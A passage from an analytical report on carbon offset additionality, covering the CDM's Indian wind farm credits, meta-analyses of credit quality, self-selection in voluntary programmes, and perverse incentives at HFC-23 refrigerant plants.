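The method counts a registered farm only if a weaker farm without credits opened in the same state that year. Jangi would not have been counted if Surajbari had not existed and no other farm nearby had been worse. The method also leaves out a registered farm that is bigger and windier than its uncredited neighbour but slightly further from the grid. Farms missing from the data can only lower the count, and when the researchers added random errors to their measurements, the count also tended to fall.

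Calel and colleagues also tested the method on wind farms whose need for credits was fairly clear. The owners of 124 farms had applied for credits without success and built anyway, so all of these farms were non-additional, but the method would have flagged only 43% of them. The researchers also could not match about 200 approved projects to any finished wind farm. If owners abandoned these projects because they were unprofitable even with credits, the method should flag very few, and it flags 6.8%. This second check is less reliable because some of the 200 may have gone ahead in a different form. Together, the two checks suggest that the method misses many non-additional farms and wrongly flags few others.

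### Worse than a lottery

Most wind farms in India might have been non-additional to begin with, so a high share of non-additional farms in the CDM does not show that its screening was bad. To test the screening, Calel and colleagues compared the CDM with a lottery. They drew farms at random from all those that opened each year, picking as many as the CDM had registered, and repeated this 100,000 times. The random draws included fewer blatantly non-additional farms than the CDM did 67% of the time, and such farms received fewer credits 99.6% of the time.

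The CDM therefore did about as well as the lottery when measured by number of farms, but much worse when measured by credits, because it favoured large farms, which earn the most credits. The lottery includes farms whose owners never applied, so the comparison tests the whole process rather than just the Executive Board's decisions.

One explanation is that India's government, which had to approve every project, had its own goals. Large wind farms in windy places add the most to a country's energy supply, but they are also the least likely to need credits. According to a leaked diplomatic cable from 2008, the head of India's CDM authority, who also chaired the Executive Board at the time, admitted that the authority took developers at their word on additionality. The Board had little chance to catch the errors later because it had to decide about five applications every working day, and nearly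 15 a day in the busiest year.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The main risk is that registered farms had costs the researchers could not see. If Jangi had been much harder to reach or finance than Surajbari, it might have needed credits despite its size. The available data show no sign of this. Registered farms were slightly more likely to be in villages with a paved road (88%, compared with 86% for other farms) or a bank branch (49%, compared with 45%), and neither difference was statistically significant.

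Calel and colleagues also tested how large a hidden cost would have to be to explain their result. If a farm counts as blatantly non-additional only when its weaker neighbour is at least 1.2 times as far from the grid, with at most 1/1.2 of the capacity and wind output, the number of false credits falls from 27 million to 16 million. If the neighbour must be twice as far from the grid, with half the capacity and wind output, more than 5 million remain. In other tests, the researchers changed which farms they compared or how they counted them.

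| Version of the test | Registered farms caught | False credits (millions) | Draws in which a lottery does better on credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 54% | 27.0 | 99.6% |
| Same turbine manufacturer | 27% | 6.5 | 59% |
| Same district and year | 30% | 12.8 | 82% |
| Same village and year | 13% | 4.2 | 70% |
| Developers with an earlier CDM project | 34% | 17.5 | 70% |
| Two weaker neighbours required | 31% | 14.4 | 80% |
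| Nearly equal capacity | 10% | 2.5 | 98% |
| Only part of each farm counts as non-additional | 54% | 8.3 | 28% |

The narrower comparisons identify fewer non-additional farms mainly because they leave fewer farms to compare. Many villages have no farm without credits, but that does not make the registered farms there additional. The lottery column is more informative because a narrower comparison also reduces the number of non-additional farms that a lottery would pick. The CDM still usually does worse than the lottery.

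The last two rows cast more doubt on the headline figure. When the researchers compared only farms of nearly equal capacity, they classed just 10% as non-additional, so most of the result depends on the assumption that a bigger farm is a better investment. The final row relaxes that assumption by supposing that, without credits, a developer would still have built a farm, but only one as large as the biggest weaker neighbour. If Surajbari were that neighbour, only 7.5 of Jangi's 91.8 megawatts would count as non-additional.

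Calel and colleagues report that shortages of land and capital limited the size of wind farms. If credits helped a developer raise money for a bigger farm, some of the extra capacity was additional. On this most cautious assumption, about a sixth of the credits were false. That is far less than half, but it is still millions of credits for projects that had passed every test. Calel and colleagues think the assumption is too generous to the CDM, because if a small farm is profitable, a larger one on a better site should be more profitable.

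### Benefits to other wind farms

Credits may also have helped wind farms that never received any. If so, the CDM reduced emissions by more than its own projects suggest, and it may have influenced some of the weak farms in the comparison. Calel and colleagues tested two ways this could have happened.

The first is that a registered farm makes it easier to build others nearby, for example because local contractors gain experience. To test this, the researchers compared each registered farm only with farms completed in the 12 months before it, and the result hardly changed. The second is that a developer submits its best project for credits and uses the income to build a weaker one. When the researchers removed every farm whose developer already had CDM support, the share of blatantly non-additional farms fell from 54% to 44%, and the number of false credits fell to 22 million.

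Calel and colleagues could not rule out a broader effect on the industry. Wind farms that needed credits may have helped to create suppliers and experienced lenders, which later made other farms possible. But this effect would have to be large to cancel out the damage. The blatantly non-additional farms received about 27 million credits and the others about 25 million. If all the others were additional, each of their credits would have to represent about 2.1 tonnes of real reductions to make up the total. If only half of their credits were genuine, each genuine credit would have to represent more than four tonnes. The researchers estimate that, to cancel out the damage, credits would need to have been responsible for half of India's unsubsidised wind capacity.

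A non-additional farm may also have trained workers and attracted lenders, but it would have done so without credits, so the CDM did not cause those benefits. A farm that exists only because of credits may have harmful side effects, such as taking land or grid connections that another developer would have used. According to *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (2026), the two most common additionality tests consider only a project's direct reductions, so they miss both helpful and harmful side effects.

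### From Indian wind to the whole CDM

Calel and colleagues calculate that if the same share of credits was false across the whole CDM, the programme would have allowed an extra 6.1 billion tonnes of emissions, causing $1.2 trillion in damage. The emissions figure is much too high, mainly because the CDM never issued that many credits.

The published paper forecasts that the CDM will generate 10.65 billion credits by 2030, but it is closing with about 2.47 billion issued. If 52% of those were false, the total would be about 1.3 billion tonnes, roughly a fifth of the published estimate. That estimate matches 52% of the 11.8 billion credits forecast in Calel and colleagues' 2021 draft, so it may be left over from that version. Using the published paper's own forecast would give 5.5 billion. The calculation also assumes that polluters use every credit, although many were still unused in late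 2025.

The share of false credits probably also differed for other types of project. Calel and colleagues chose Indian wind because experts had expected the CDM to work well there, so they see their result as close to the best the programme could do. But the share for Indian wind is a poor guide to coal mine and landfill gas projects, whose owners had little reason to invest without credits.

### An estimate for almost a billion credits

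Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) combined earlier studies to cover more types of project in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*. They included only studies with a credible stand-in for what would have happened without the project, such as similar land outside it or the same factory before it could earn credits. They found 14 studies covering 2,346 credited projects and 51 studies of similar efforts that earned no credits. They concluded that less than 16% of the credits issued to the projects they examined represented real reductions.

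For each project they calculated what they call an offset achievement ratio:

**achievement ratio = A × (B − P − L) / C**

B, P and L are researchers' estimates of baseline emissions, project emissions and leakage, and C is the number of credits issued. A is the additionality factor, which runs from 0 for a project that would have happened anyway to 1 for a fully additional one. Suppose a project receives 100,000 credits, and researchers estimate that emissions were 40,000 tonnes below the true baseline. If A is 1, the ratio is 40%.

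Probst and colleagues then averaged the ratios for each type of project, giving more weight to projects with more credits. If a project with 10,000 credits has a ratio of 100% and one with 90,000 has a ratio of 10%, the average is 19%. This is the right average for estimating real tonnes, but a few large projects can determine the result.

| Project type | Share of credits that were real | Evidence |
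|---|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants | 68% | A few chemical plants |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% | 48 projects |
| Destroying SF₆, another industrial gas | 16% | Two projects in Russia |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | 52 projects |
| Wind farms in China | 0% | 1,494 registered projects |
| Changing how forests are managed in the United States | 0% | 106 projects |

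The method varied by project type. For deforestation, Probst and colleagues multiplied estimates of how much forest each project had saved by the carbon stored per hectare. For the chemical plants, they compared waste gas production with and without the chance to earn credits. For cookstoves, they relied mainly on a study that recalculated developers' claims using better estimates of stove use. Where there was no statistically significant reduction, they set the ratio to zero.

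The studies covered projects and methodologies that had produced 972 million credits. Applying the ratios to these credits gives about 160 million tonnes of real reductions, leaving 812 million tonnes that were credited but not achieved. The real share from these rounded figures is about 16.5%, negligibly different from "less than 16%".

### The evidence behind the 16%

The 16% figure comes from only ten studies. Carbon Market Watch's *Cooking the climate books* (2024), a campaign group's summary, refers to a review of 65, but 51 of those examined uncredited efforts. Probst and colleagues left these out of the calculation and used them only to discuss why projects succeed or fail. A charity's cookstove programme may differ from one that sells credits, but that is no objection to the 16%. Four of the other 14 studies also did not fit the calculation, including the one by Calel and colleagues,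 which gives only a minimum for non-additional projects.

Of the 2,346 projects, 1,966 are wind farms in China and India, and the estimate excludes the Indian ones. Everything outside wind comes from roughly 200 projects. At least five of the ten studies share an author with the review, so it is not an outside check on those authors' earlier work. The overlap does not mean the studies are wrong, and two researchers extracted the results independently.

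The figure for Chinese wind is especially uncertain. It comes from a chapter of a doctoral thesis by Chan and Huenteler, who found no significant evidence that farms with credits were less profitable than farms without them. Probst and colleagues treated this as proof that none of the credited farms was additional, but a study can fail to detect a difference that exists. The comparison may also be weak, since Calel and colleagues considered studying China but could not identify any wind farms there without CDM support. Most Chinese wind credits were still probably false, given how little they added to a farm's returns, but an estimate of exactly zero is too precise.

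Estimates for deforestation, the largest source of false credits in the total, also vary. One research team found that projects had achieved 8% of the reductions they claimed, while another found 42% for a partly different set. On the 26 projects that both teams studied, their estimates were much closer, at 10.5% and 18.5%, so much of the disagreement seems to come from which projects each team included.

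Other omissions probably make the 16% too high. Few of the studies looked at leakage, and the main cookstove study did not check whether the projects were additional. The estimate also does not account for the risk that a protected forest later burns down or that two projects claim the same reduction.

### The other four-fifths of credits

The 972 million credits are 19% of all those issued by the CDM, its sister programme for countries with emissions limits, and the four main independent registries. From the study alone, the real share of all these credits could be anywhere from about 3%, if every other credit were false, to about 84%, if every other credit were real.

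Probst and colleagues call the 812 million false credits a lower bound, because research outside their review has found problems in other types of project. That is reasonable for the number of false credits, but the share of all credits that was real could still be higher than 16%. They found no suitable studies of waste management, which includes landfill gas, or of industrial manufacturing, which in their classification includes coal mine methane. Landfill and coal mine projects depended heavily on income from credits, so a larger share of the unstudied credits could be real, although nobody has shown this.

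HFC-23 projects show how much the overall share of real reductions depends on the mix of projects. Factories had no commercial reason to destroy the gas, so these projects were very likely additional. About a third of their credited reductions were still not real, mostly because plants produced more waste gas when they could earn credits for destroying it. Chemical projects of all kinds have received about 1.1 billion credits, more than the 972 million covered by the estimate, so many of those credits must be outside it. If researchers added another 500 million HFC-23 credits and found that 68% were real, the overall share would double to 34%, even though no project had performed better.

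The 68% figure is uncertain. Only two of the 19 HFC-23 projects in the CDM study had periods without credits that Probst and colleagues could use for comparison. The rest of the evidence comes from Russia, where the SF₆ projects did much worse. The HFC-23 result is good evidence that a project can be additional and still receive too many credits, but it does not show that about two-thirds of industrial gas credits were real.

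### Replies from the registries and newer research

The registries have mostly responded to the individual studies. Gold Standard called the main cookstove study flawed and argued that the study had not found actual overestimation. If Gold Standard is right, the total would change substantially, but the main conclusion would hold. Household projects account for about 3% of all credits, or roughly 160 million. Even if all of these were cookstove credits within the estimate, and every one represented a real reduction, the overall share of real reductions would rise only to about 31%.

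Verra argues that its rules have improved. In *Beyond the Headlines*, a reply to criticism of auditors, it says critics fail to separate old rules from current ones. This is a fair point about future credits. Verra and Gold Standard no longer accept wind farms in most countries, so the figure for Chinese wind is a poor guide to the credits they will issue from now on. But the new rules don't change whether credits already issued represented real reductions. The new rules are also hard to judge. When Verra published its *Response to Corporate Accountability Report on the Voluntary Carbon Market*, it had not yet issued any credits under its new methodologies for forests and cookstoves.

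Newer research has not produced a better overall estimate. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025), a review of other reviews, repeats the figure of less than 16% without adding evidence for it. More usefully, Chen and colleagues found that emissions rose at Chinese manufacturers with CDM projects. Probst and colleagues had found no suitable studies of the industrial sector, which includes manufacturers.

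## Why the projects with the most generous baselines are the ones that join

An offset programme can issue far too many credits even if its baselines are right on average. If every plant had to take part, the excess credits of some would cancel the shortfalls of others. But offset programmes are voluntary, and owners who can see that their plant's baseline is too low stay out. Those who join mostly have baselines that are accurate or too high. Insurers face the same problem of self-selection when the people keenest to buy cover are those who expect to claim.

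### Ten plants

Suppose ten plants each emit 100 tonnes a year, and each can cut 10 tonnes at a cost of $5 a tonne. Credits sell for $10 a tonne. The regulator estimates every plant's baseline incorrectly, giving five plants 120 tonnes and the other five 80, although the average of 100 is correct.

A plant with a baseline of 120 cuts its emissions to 90 and receives 30 credits, so it earns $300 for a cut that cost $50. A plant with a baseline of 80 would still be 10 tonnes over its baseline after the same cut, so it would spend $50 and earn nothing. The five plants with baselines of 120 join and the others stay out. The regulator issues 150 credits for 50 tonnes of real cuts, and if factories under a cap use all the credits, total emissions rise by 100 tonnes.

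The obvious response is to make every baseline stricter.

| Change to every baseline | Baselines | Plants that join | Credits issued | Real cuts (tonnes) | Change in total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise by 20 | 140 and 100 | 10 | 300 | 100 | +200 |
| None | 120 and 80 | 5 | 150 | 50 | +100 |
| Lower by 20 | 100 and 60 | 5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Lower by 24 | 96 and 56 | 5 | 30 | 50 | −20 |
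| Lower by 30 | 90 and 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering every baseline by 20 ends the over-crediting, but half the plants still stay out and don't make the cheap cuts available to them. Lowering by 24 even helps the climate, because each plant that joins receives only 6 credits for a 10-tonne cut. If the regulator lowers baselines by 30, no plant can earn credits, so none would join. Raising every baseline by 20 brings in all ten plants and all 100 tonnes of cuts, but two-thirds of the credits are false.

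The useful range is narrow, from 20 to 25 tonnes, and the regulator could find it only by knowing the plants' true emissions. A regulator who knew them would simply give every plant a baseline of 100.

### The formal statement

Let *t* be a plant's true baseline and *b* the one the regulator assigns, so that *b* = *t* + *e*, where *e* is the error. Across all plants the errors average zero. The plant can cut *q* tonnes at a total cost of *c*, and credits sell at price *p*. If it joins and makes the cut, it emits *t* − *q* and receives *b* − (*t* − *q*) = *e* + *q* credits. It joins if these are worth at least what the cut costs, which means

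**e ≥ −k, where k = q − c/p**

A baseline can be up to *k* tonnes too low before the plant loses money by joining. In the example, *k* is 10 − 50/10 = 5, so a plant joins if its baseline is at least 95.

The average error over all plants combines those that join with those that stay out:

**0 = (share in × mean error in) + (share out × mean error out)**

Because *k* is never negative for a cut worth making, every plant that stays out has a baseline below its true one, so the mean error among those plants is negative. The mean error among the plants that join must therefore be positive, unless nobody stays out. Each joining plant's error equals its number of excess credits, so the programme over-credits. This holds even if the plants' costs differ. A flat fee for joining makes the over-crediting worse because it drives out some of the plants with accurate baselines.

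The amount of over-crediting depends on how large the errors are compared with *k*. For example, the same plants could have errors that follow a bell curve.

| Typical error (standard deviation) | Plants that join | False credits per joining plant | False share of all credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tonnes | 99% | 0.04 | less than 1% |
| 10 tonnes | 69% | 5.1 | 34% |
| 20 tonnes | 60% | 12.9 | 56% |

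Self-selection hardly matters when baseline errors are 2%, but it dominates once the errors are as large as the emissions cuts. A mediocre baseline can be good enough for a project that destroys most of a waste gas, while a project that cuts a factory's fuel use by a few percent needs a very accurate one.

The analysis so far is generous to the regulator because it assumes that errors in the baselines average zero. There was little reason to expect that in the CDM, because developers proposed their own baselines.

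### American power stations that volunteered for a cap

Some of the best evidence on self-selection comes from the Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations. The programme issued tradeable allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. From 1995 it covered the 263 dirtiest large generating units (a unit is one generator and its boiler), and most others had to join in 2000. Until then, a utility could volunteer some of its other units. These units received allowances based mostly on their past emissions, and the utility could sell any surplus, save it for later or use it at its dirtier units.

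*Voluntary Compliance with Market-Based Environmental Policy* (Montero 1999) examined the scheme's first year, when 182 of 620 eligible units volunteered. These units' emissions had fallen by 29% between 1985 and 1993, before the scheme could have affected them, while emissions at the units that stayed out had risen by 19%. The fall was mainly due to cheaper rail freight, which made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming affordable for power stations in the Midwest. A unit that had switched coal for this reason still received allowances for much of the sulphur it used to emit.

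To estimate what the volunteers would have emitted in 1995 without joining, Montero compared the change in their emission rates since 1993 with the change at other units, allowing for factors such as distance from the Wyoming mines and state pollution laws. He estimated about 1.08 million tons. The volunteers actually emitted 0.85 million tons and received allowances for 1.33 million. Roughly 226,000 tons of the difference were real cuts, and the other 250,000 allowances were for pollution the volunteers would not have emitted even if they had stayed out.

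The split between real cuts and surplus allowances is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the real cuts runs from 74,000 to 378,000 tons, and each ton subtracted from the estimate of real cuts adds one surplus allowance. The calculation also credits the scheme with any unexplained fall in the volunteers' emission rates after 1993. Montero looked for signs that these units were already on a steeper downward path between 1988 and 1993, for reasons the model did not capture, and found none.

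Units that could cut emissions cheaply were also more likely to join. Montero estimated that an average coal-fired unit had a 32% chance of joining. The chance was 84% for a unit with a surplus one standard deviation larger, and 70% for one with an emission rate one standard deviation higher, which usually means that it can make cheap cuts. Some utilities enrolled units mainly because early entry exempted those units from later limits on nitrogen oxides.

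Whether the scheme did more harm than good depends on how much damage a ton of sulphur dioxide does. Shifting cuts to units that could make them more cheaply saved about $17 million, and the surplus allowances saved utilities another $32 million by letting them cut less. At $300 of damage per ton, the extra pollution cost about $51 million, for a net loss of $2 million. The confidence interval runs from a loss of $25 million to a gain of $21 million, so at $300 per ton the scheme may have done no net harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency's damage estimate is much higher, and using it gives a net loss of several hundred million dollars.

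Regulators had tried to prevent this. The original formula took the lower of two past emission rates, and after environmental groups complained, the final version took the lowest of four. But that version still relied on figures from 1990 or earlier, and the coal market kept changing after that.

### Strict baselines and empty programmes

The Acid Rain Program tried only one level of strictness. In *The Trouble With Voluntary Emissions Trading*, Millard-Ball (2012) simulated a range of levels for sectoral crediting, a proposed alternative to the CDM. Each developing country would have a single baseline for an entire sector, in this case transport. It could sell credits if the sector's emissions were below the baseline and would owe nothing if they were above it.

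The simulation started with a regulator in 2002 who wrote a formula to predict each country's transport emissions in 2007. The formula could adjust for actual economic growth and oil prices, but its median error was still 15.5%. Millard-Ball then set baselines at anything from 70% to 130% of the predicted emissions, assumed that each country knew its own true baseline, and worked out which countries would find it worthwhile to make cuts.

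At a carbon price of $20 a tonne, real reductions made up less than a quarter of the credits at every baseline tested. That share was highest when baselines were set at 83% of predicted emissions, but fewer than a quarter of countries then took part. More generous baselines brought in more countries but cut the real share to as little as 10%. However strict the baselines were, world emissions fell only if rich countries tightened their own caps to make up for the false credits.

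Millard-Ball also tried much more favorable assumptions: a price of $50 and a forecast only one year ahead, which had a median error of 5.5%. When baselines were set at 74% of the prediction, every credit was real, but only Azerbaijan and Lebanon took part. At 116%, almost every country took part, and 28% of the credits were real. World emissions fell only if the regulator set baselines between 92% and 95%, and then by at most 24 million tonnes a year.

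Stricter baselines did not always produce better credits, either. In the $20 case, India made cuts only if baselines were at least 80% of the prediction, and its entry more than doubled the number of real credits. A slightly stricter rule would have kept India out and lost more than half of the real credits, while countries with lucky baselines went on selling false ones. The regulator could not have known this threshold in advance.

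A higher carbon price helps because it raises *k*. Countries make larger cuts and can cover the cost by selling fewer credits. At a carbon price of $20, the regulator had to set baselines at 107% of the prediction to get 25 million tonnes of real reductions, and buyers paid about $190 for each real tonne once the false credits were included. At $40, baselines of 92% were enough, and each real tonne cost $151.

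These results come from simulations, and transport is a hard case because the affordable emissions cuts are small compared with the forecast errors. A sector with large, cheap cuts would do better.

### Growing firms

Among Chinese manufacturers in the CDM, self-selection worked largely through firms' growth rather than errors in the baseline. Chen, Ryan and Xu (2025), in *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets*, matched firms that started offset projects with similar firms that never applied. Over four years, emissions at the project firms rose by 49% relative to the others. Chen and colleagues report that these firms had forecast a 20% fall when they applied. Emissions also rose by 25% at rejected applicants, so the type of firm that applied must explain part of the increase.

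To separate the causes, Chen and colleagues modelled both the firm's decision to propose a project and the CDM Board's decision to approve it. They attribute 35 of the 49 percentage points to selection, because fast-growing firms were more likely to apply and to win approval. They attribute the other 14 to the projects themselves, which made the firms more efficient and so cheaper to expand. On this estimate, the CDM caused less than a third of the 49% rise, but it also issued credits that let European buyers emit more.

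The split depends on the model, and one finding doesn't fit the model well. Emissions per unit of output stayed flat at the project firms, although they should have fallen if the new equipment worked as promised. Whatever the split, Chen and colleagues estimate the climate damage at $89 a ton, about four times the combined gains of buyers and sellers.

Liu and Martin (2016) identified the Indian manufacturers behind more than 600 CDM projects. After allowing for size and industry, they saw no evidence of the pattern Montero had found, in which emissions were already falling before the owner applied. This counts against the simplest form of self-selection in Indian industry, but a test based on past emissions cannot detect owners who apply because of what they expect to happen. It would miss a firm that was about to expand, as many in China were.

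### Farmland that nobody was going to plough

The US government pays farmers to take land out of production through the Conservation Reserve Program, the world's largest auction of this kind. The government scores farmers' bids and awards contracts to those above a cutoff. In *Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets*, Aspelund and Russo (2024) linked the bids to satellite records of how farmers used the land.

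Aspelund and Russo compared bids that had just won with bids that had just lost. Farmers on either side of the cutoff should be much alike, so any later difference in land use is probably due to the contract. They found that the contract made no difference to land use for three out of four winners near the cutoff. That share could be higher or lower among farmers whose scores were well above the cutoff.

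A farmer who plans to leave a field idle gives up nothing by promising not to plough it and can accept almost any payment. A neighbour who would have planted maize needs enough to replace the crop. When the government favours low bids in an auction, it therefore tends to pick the idle field. An offset market that pays everyone the same price has a similar effect, because that price is most attractive to owners who have nothing to give up.

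### If owners know no more than the regulator

Van Benthem and Kerr (2013), in *Scale and Transfers in International Emissions Offset Programs*, model voluntary schemes to protect forests. In their model, landowners self-select because they can choose whether to join and know more about their true baselines than the regulator does.

Suppose instead that none of the ten plants knows whether its baseline is too high or too low. All ten sign up and cut 10 tonnes each, and any plant that emits more than its baseline has to buy credits to cover the difference. The five with baselines of 120 earn 150 credits, and the five with baselines of 80 have to buy 50. The baseline errors cancel out, so the net total is 100 credits for 100 tonnes cut.

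But offset programmes do not usually penalise sellers whose emissions exceed their baseline, so the five unlucky plants receive nothing and the regulator issues 150 credits for the same 100 tonnes. Because the rule rewards good luck without deducting for bad luck, it issues too many credits even when nobody has private information.

Millard-Ball found the same thing after varying how well countries could predict their own emissions. When they could do so only a little better than the regulator, many countries made no effort to cut emissions and still had credits to sell, because their emissions happened to fall below the baseline. At a price of $20, up to 26% of participating countries made cuts and lost money. Even if the regulator could refuse credits to countries that had made no cuts, only about a third of the remaining credits would represent real reductions. Making countries liable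 for emissions above their baselines would end the windfalls, but fewer would want to join, because a country that grew faster than expected would have to buy credits on top of paying for its cuts.

Owners can have an advantage over the regulator even when both see the same data. By 1993, anyone could see in the data that sulphur emissions from American power stations had declined. Utilities could act on this, but the EPA couldn't change the number of allowances, which the rules had already fixed. Whenever a regulator sets a baseline in advance and owners decide later whether to join, the owners can use newer information than the regulator did.

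### If nobody can stay out

If the plants know everything but must all take part, and must buy credits when they miss their baselines, the total is again 100 credits for 100 tonnes. This is unfair to individual plants, since five gain $250 each while five others lose $150 each through no fault of their own, but the total is correct for the climate.

Compulsory participation prevents false credits overall only if the errors in the baselines cancel out. If the baselines are 20 tonnes too high on average, as in the first row of the table of ten plants, all ten take part and the programme still issues 200 false credits. A compulsory charge, on AI developers for example, would therefore avoid self-selection but not a bias that all the baselines share.

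The CDM could not have made participation compulsory, because its purpose was to reach countries that had not accepted limits on their emissions. But a voluntary programme can limit owners' freedom to choose which sites to enter. Van Benthem and Kerr simulated 10,000 forest plots whose baselines were right on average. As they grouped more plots under a single baseline, owners saved more forest and a smaller share of the credits was false, because an owner could no longer enter only the plots with generous baselines. If one company owned all ten plants and had to enter them together, its baseline would be 1,000 tonnes and it would earn 100 credits for 100 tonnes of cuts. American utilities, by contrast, could volunteer one unit at a time and add or withdraw units from year to year.

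Baselines that cover larger areas help only to the extent that the errors within each area are independent. Millard-Ball's simulation gave each country one baseline for all its transport and still produced mostly false credits, because misjudging a national trend skews the expected emissions of every car and lorry in the country.

### If the price can differ

Some campaigners and researchers have proposed paying less for each credit to make up for the false ones. Suppose the regulator in the ten-plant example pays $4 per credit instead of $10. No plant makes the cuts, because they cost $5 a tonne, but the five plants with baselines of 120 still sell 20 credits each without doing anything. Paying less saves buyers money, but in this example the share of false credits rises from two-thirds to 100%. Van Benthem and Kerr also find in their model that discounting raises this share, because it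 drives away owners who have real costs to cover.

Offering landowners a choice of contracts works better. In *The additionality problem with offsets*, Mason and Plantinga (2013) study contracts for storing carbon in forests when only the landowners know what they would give up. Plantinga describes each contract as combining a payment per acre of forest with a lump sum that the owner pays back.

In an invented example, Anna would keep 60 acres of forest without any payment and Ben would keep 20, but the government does not know which owner is which. Each could add 10 acres at a cost of $15 an acre and another 10 at $35. If the government pays $40 for every acre of forest, each owner adds 20 acres, and the bill is $4,800, or $120 for each new acre. Suppose it offers two contracts instead.

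| Contract | Anna's profit | Ben's profit |
|---|---|---|
| $40 an acre, less $1,800 | $900 | −$700 |
| $20 an acre, less $400 | $850 | $50 |

Anna picks the first contract and adds 20 acres. Ben picks the second and adds 10. The government pays $1,600 for 30 new acres, or about $53 each, and can tell from Anna's choice that she started with the larger forest. But because it didn't know this in advance, it has to let Anna make a large profit so that she doesn't take Ben's contract, and Ben adds fewer acres than he would have at $40.

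In *Contracting for Impure Public Goods* (2011), Mason and Plantinga simulated contracts of this kind nationally and found that they would add 50 million acres of American forest for about $4 billion a year less than a uniform subsidy. To set the lump sums, the government would need a fair idea of the range of owners it faced, and that range can be very wide. For Alabama's best farmland, Plantinga gives a future forest share between 1% and 49%.

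Aspelund and Russo tested a similar idea on their auction data. In their model, the auction becomes more efficient if the government scores each bid partly on how much the contract is likely to change land use, judging from the bid and what it can observe about the farmer and the field. A field that had been under grass for years would presumably score lower than one its owner ploughed every spring. Farmers who understood the scoring would have a reason to plough before they applied.

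## How the promise of credits changed baseline emissions

In most of the cases so far, baselines were too high because developers overstated what would have happened, or because the regulator guessed wrong and the owners who gained from the error joined. An owner can also inflate a baseline by actually emitting more, and then accurate measurement doesn't help. If a farmer ploughs a field so that the government will pay for the ploughing to stop, the farmer has not lied to anyone, and a satellite picture would show a ploughed field.

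Suppose a chemical plant would produce 200 tonnes of a waste gas a year without credits, and an offset programme issues one credit for each tonne destroyed.

| What the owner does | Gas produced | Gas claimed | Credits | False credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Overstates the gas | 200 | 300 | 300 | 100 |
| Runs the plant to make more gas | 300 | 300 | 300 | 100 |

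A gas meter would show that an owner had overstated the amount of gas, but it would confirm the figures of an owner who made more gas. The true baseline is still 200 tonnes, and no instrument can measure it. Any baseline drawn from observed behavior has this weakness, including an AI risk baseline that developers have raised through their own releases.

The harm also depends on when the owner makes the extra gas. If the owner makes it after installing an incinerator, the gas never reaches the air, and the harm comes only from the false credits. If the owner makes it earlier, to build up a record of high emissions, the gas escapes and adds to that harm.

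### A waste gas worth more than the product

The best-documented case is HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, which is a refrigerant and a raw material for fluorine-based plastics. CDM rules counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, factories could burn the gas for less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits sold for more than €24 at their peak in 2008.

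If a plant produces 3% as much HFC-23 as HCFC-22 by weight, each tonne of HCFC-22, the refrigerant, comes with 30 kilograms of HFC-23, the waste gas. That waste gas is worth 351 credits, or $3,510 at $10 a credit. The price of the refrigerant itself fell in China in 2008 from 15,000 to 8,000 yuan a tonne, or from roughly $2,100 to $1,100.

Michael Wara, a researcher at Stanford University, brought this to wide attention in 2007. His main complaint at the time was waste. He said in Marketplace's *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007) that buyers were spending heavily on one industry whose equipment cost only a small part of what they paid. According to a Macmillan textbook, Wara also calculated that in some years the companies earned more than twice as much from credits as from the coolant.

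Overpaying for a real reduction does not in itself add to emissions, but it gives a plant reason to make more HFC-23, either by making more refrigerant or by running the process less carefully. The waste ratio (HFC-23 as a percentage of the refrigerant, HCFC-22) varies from 1.4% to 4%, depending on operating conditions. For a plant making 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year, one extra percentage point means 1.17 million more credits a year, worth $11.7 million at $10 each. Without credits, the owner would want a low ratio, because making HFC-23 wastes fluorine.

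Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) report in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* that China taxed the plants' credit revenue at 65% from 2005. That would leave a plant about $1,230 of the $3,510, still more than the refrigerant sold for at its lowest price.

### Two caps, and plants that ran right up to them

The CDM's experts saw the danger early. From its third version, the methodology for HFC-23 contained two caps, which the CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* describes. A plant could earn credits only on refrigerant output up to its highest yearly level between 2000 and 2004, and only on a waste ratio up to its lowest yearly level in that period, or 3% if that was lower. Roughly:

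**credits = 11,700 × output (up to the cap) × waste ratio (up to the cap)**

The methodology also excluded plants without at least three years of operation in that period, so nobody could earn credits by building a new factory. But an existing plant still gained from every tonne up to its caps.

In 2010 the campaign group CDM Watch, now called Carbon Market Watch, asked the Board to change the methodology. Its request, *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues*, used data from 19 projects and 163 monitoring reports. Before the CDM, waste ratios had varied a good deal from year to year. Once credits were available, 11 plants kept their ratios at the cap or just above it. Another plant's ratio started below its cap, then was above it in every later report.

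The clearest evidence comes from two plants, one in Mexico and one in China, that kept running after they had used up a year's output allowance and could no longer earn credits. Both ran at much lower waste ratios than when they could earn credits. The Chinese plant averaged 1.1% over five months, below its lowest historical ratio of 1.64%. The Panel noted that its output was normal in those months, so a change in production does not explain the drop. If the plant would have run at 1.1% without credits, about a third of its credits were false. The estimate for HFC-23 projects as a whole is similar, but it relies on these same two plants.

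The crediting rules also affected how much of the refrigerant HCFC-22 plants made. One Chinese plant made a steady 15 to 20 tonnes a day until it reached its cap, then cut back or shut down, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year. The Panel counted 12 plants that stopped at the cap. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Schneider (2011) concluded that these plants set their output mainly according to the CDM's rules.

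Stopping at the cap is weaker evidence than the fall in the waste ratio, because it shows that credits influenced when a plant ran, but customers may still have wanted most of what it made. Not every owner behaved this way. Three plants had ratios that moved above and below the cap, two produced less refrigerant than the rules allowed, and six produced more than they could earn credits for.

### Raising the record before the rules applied

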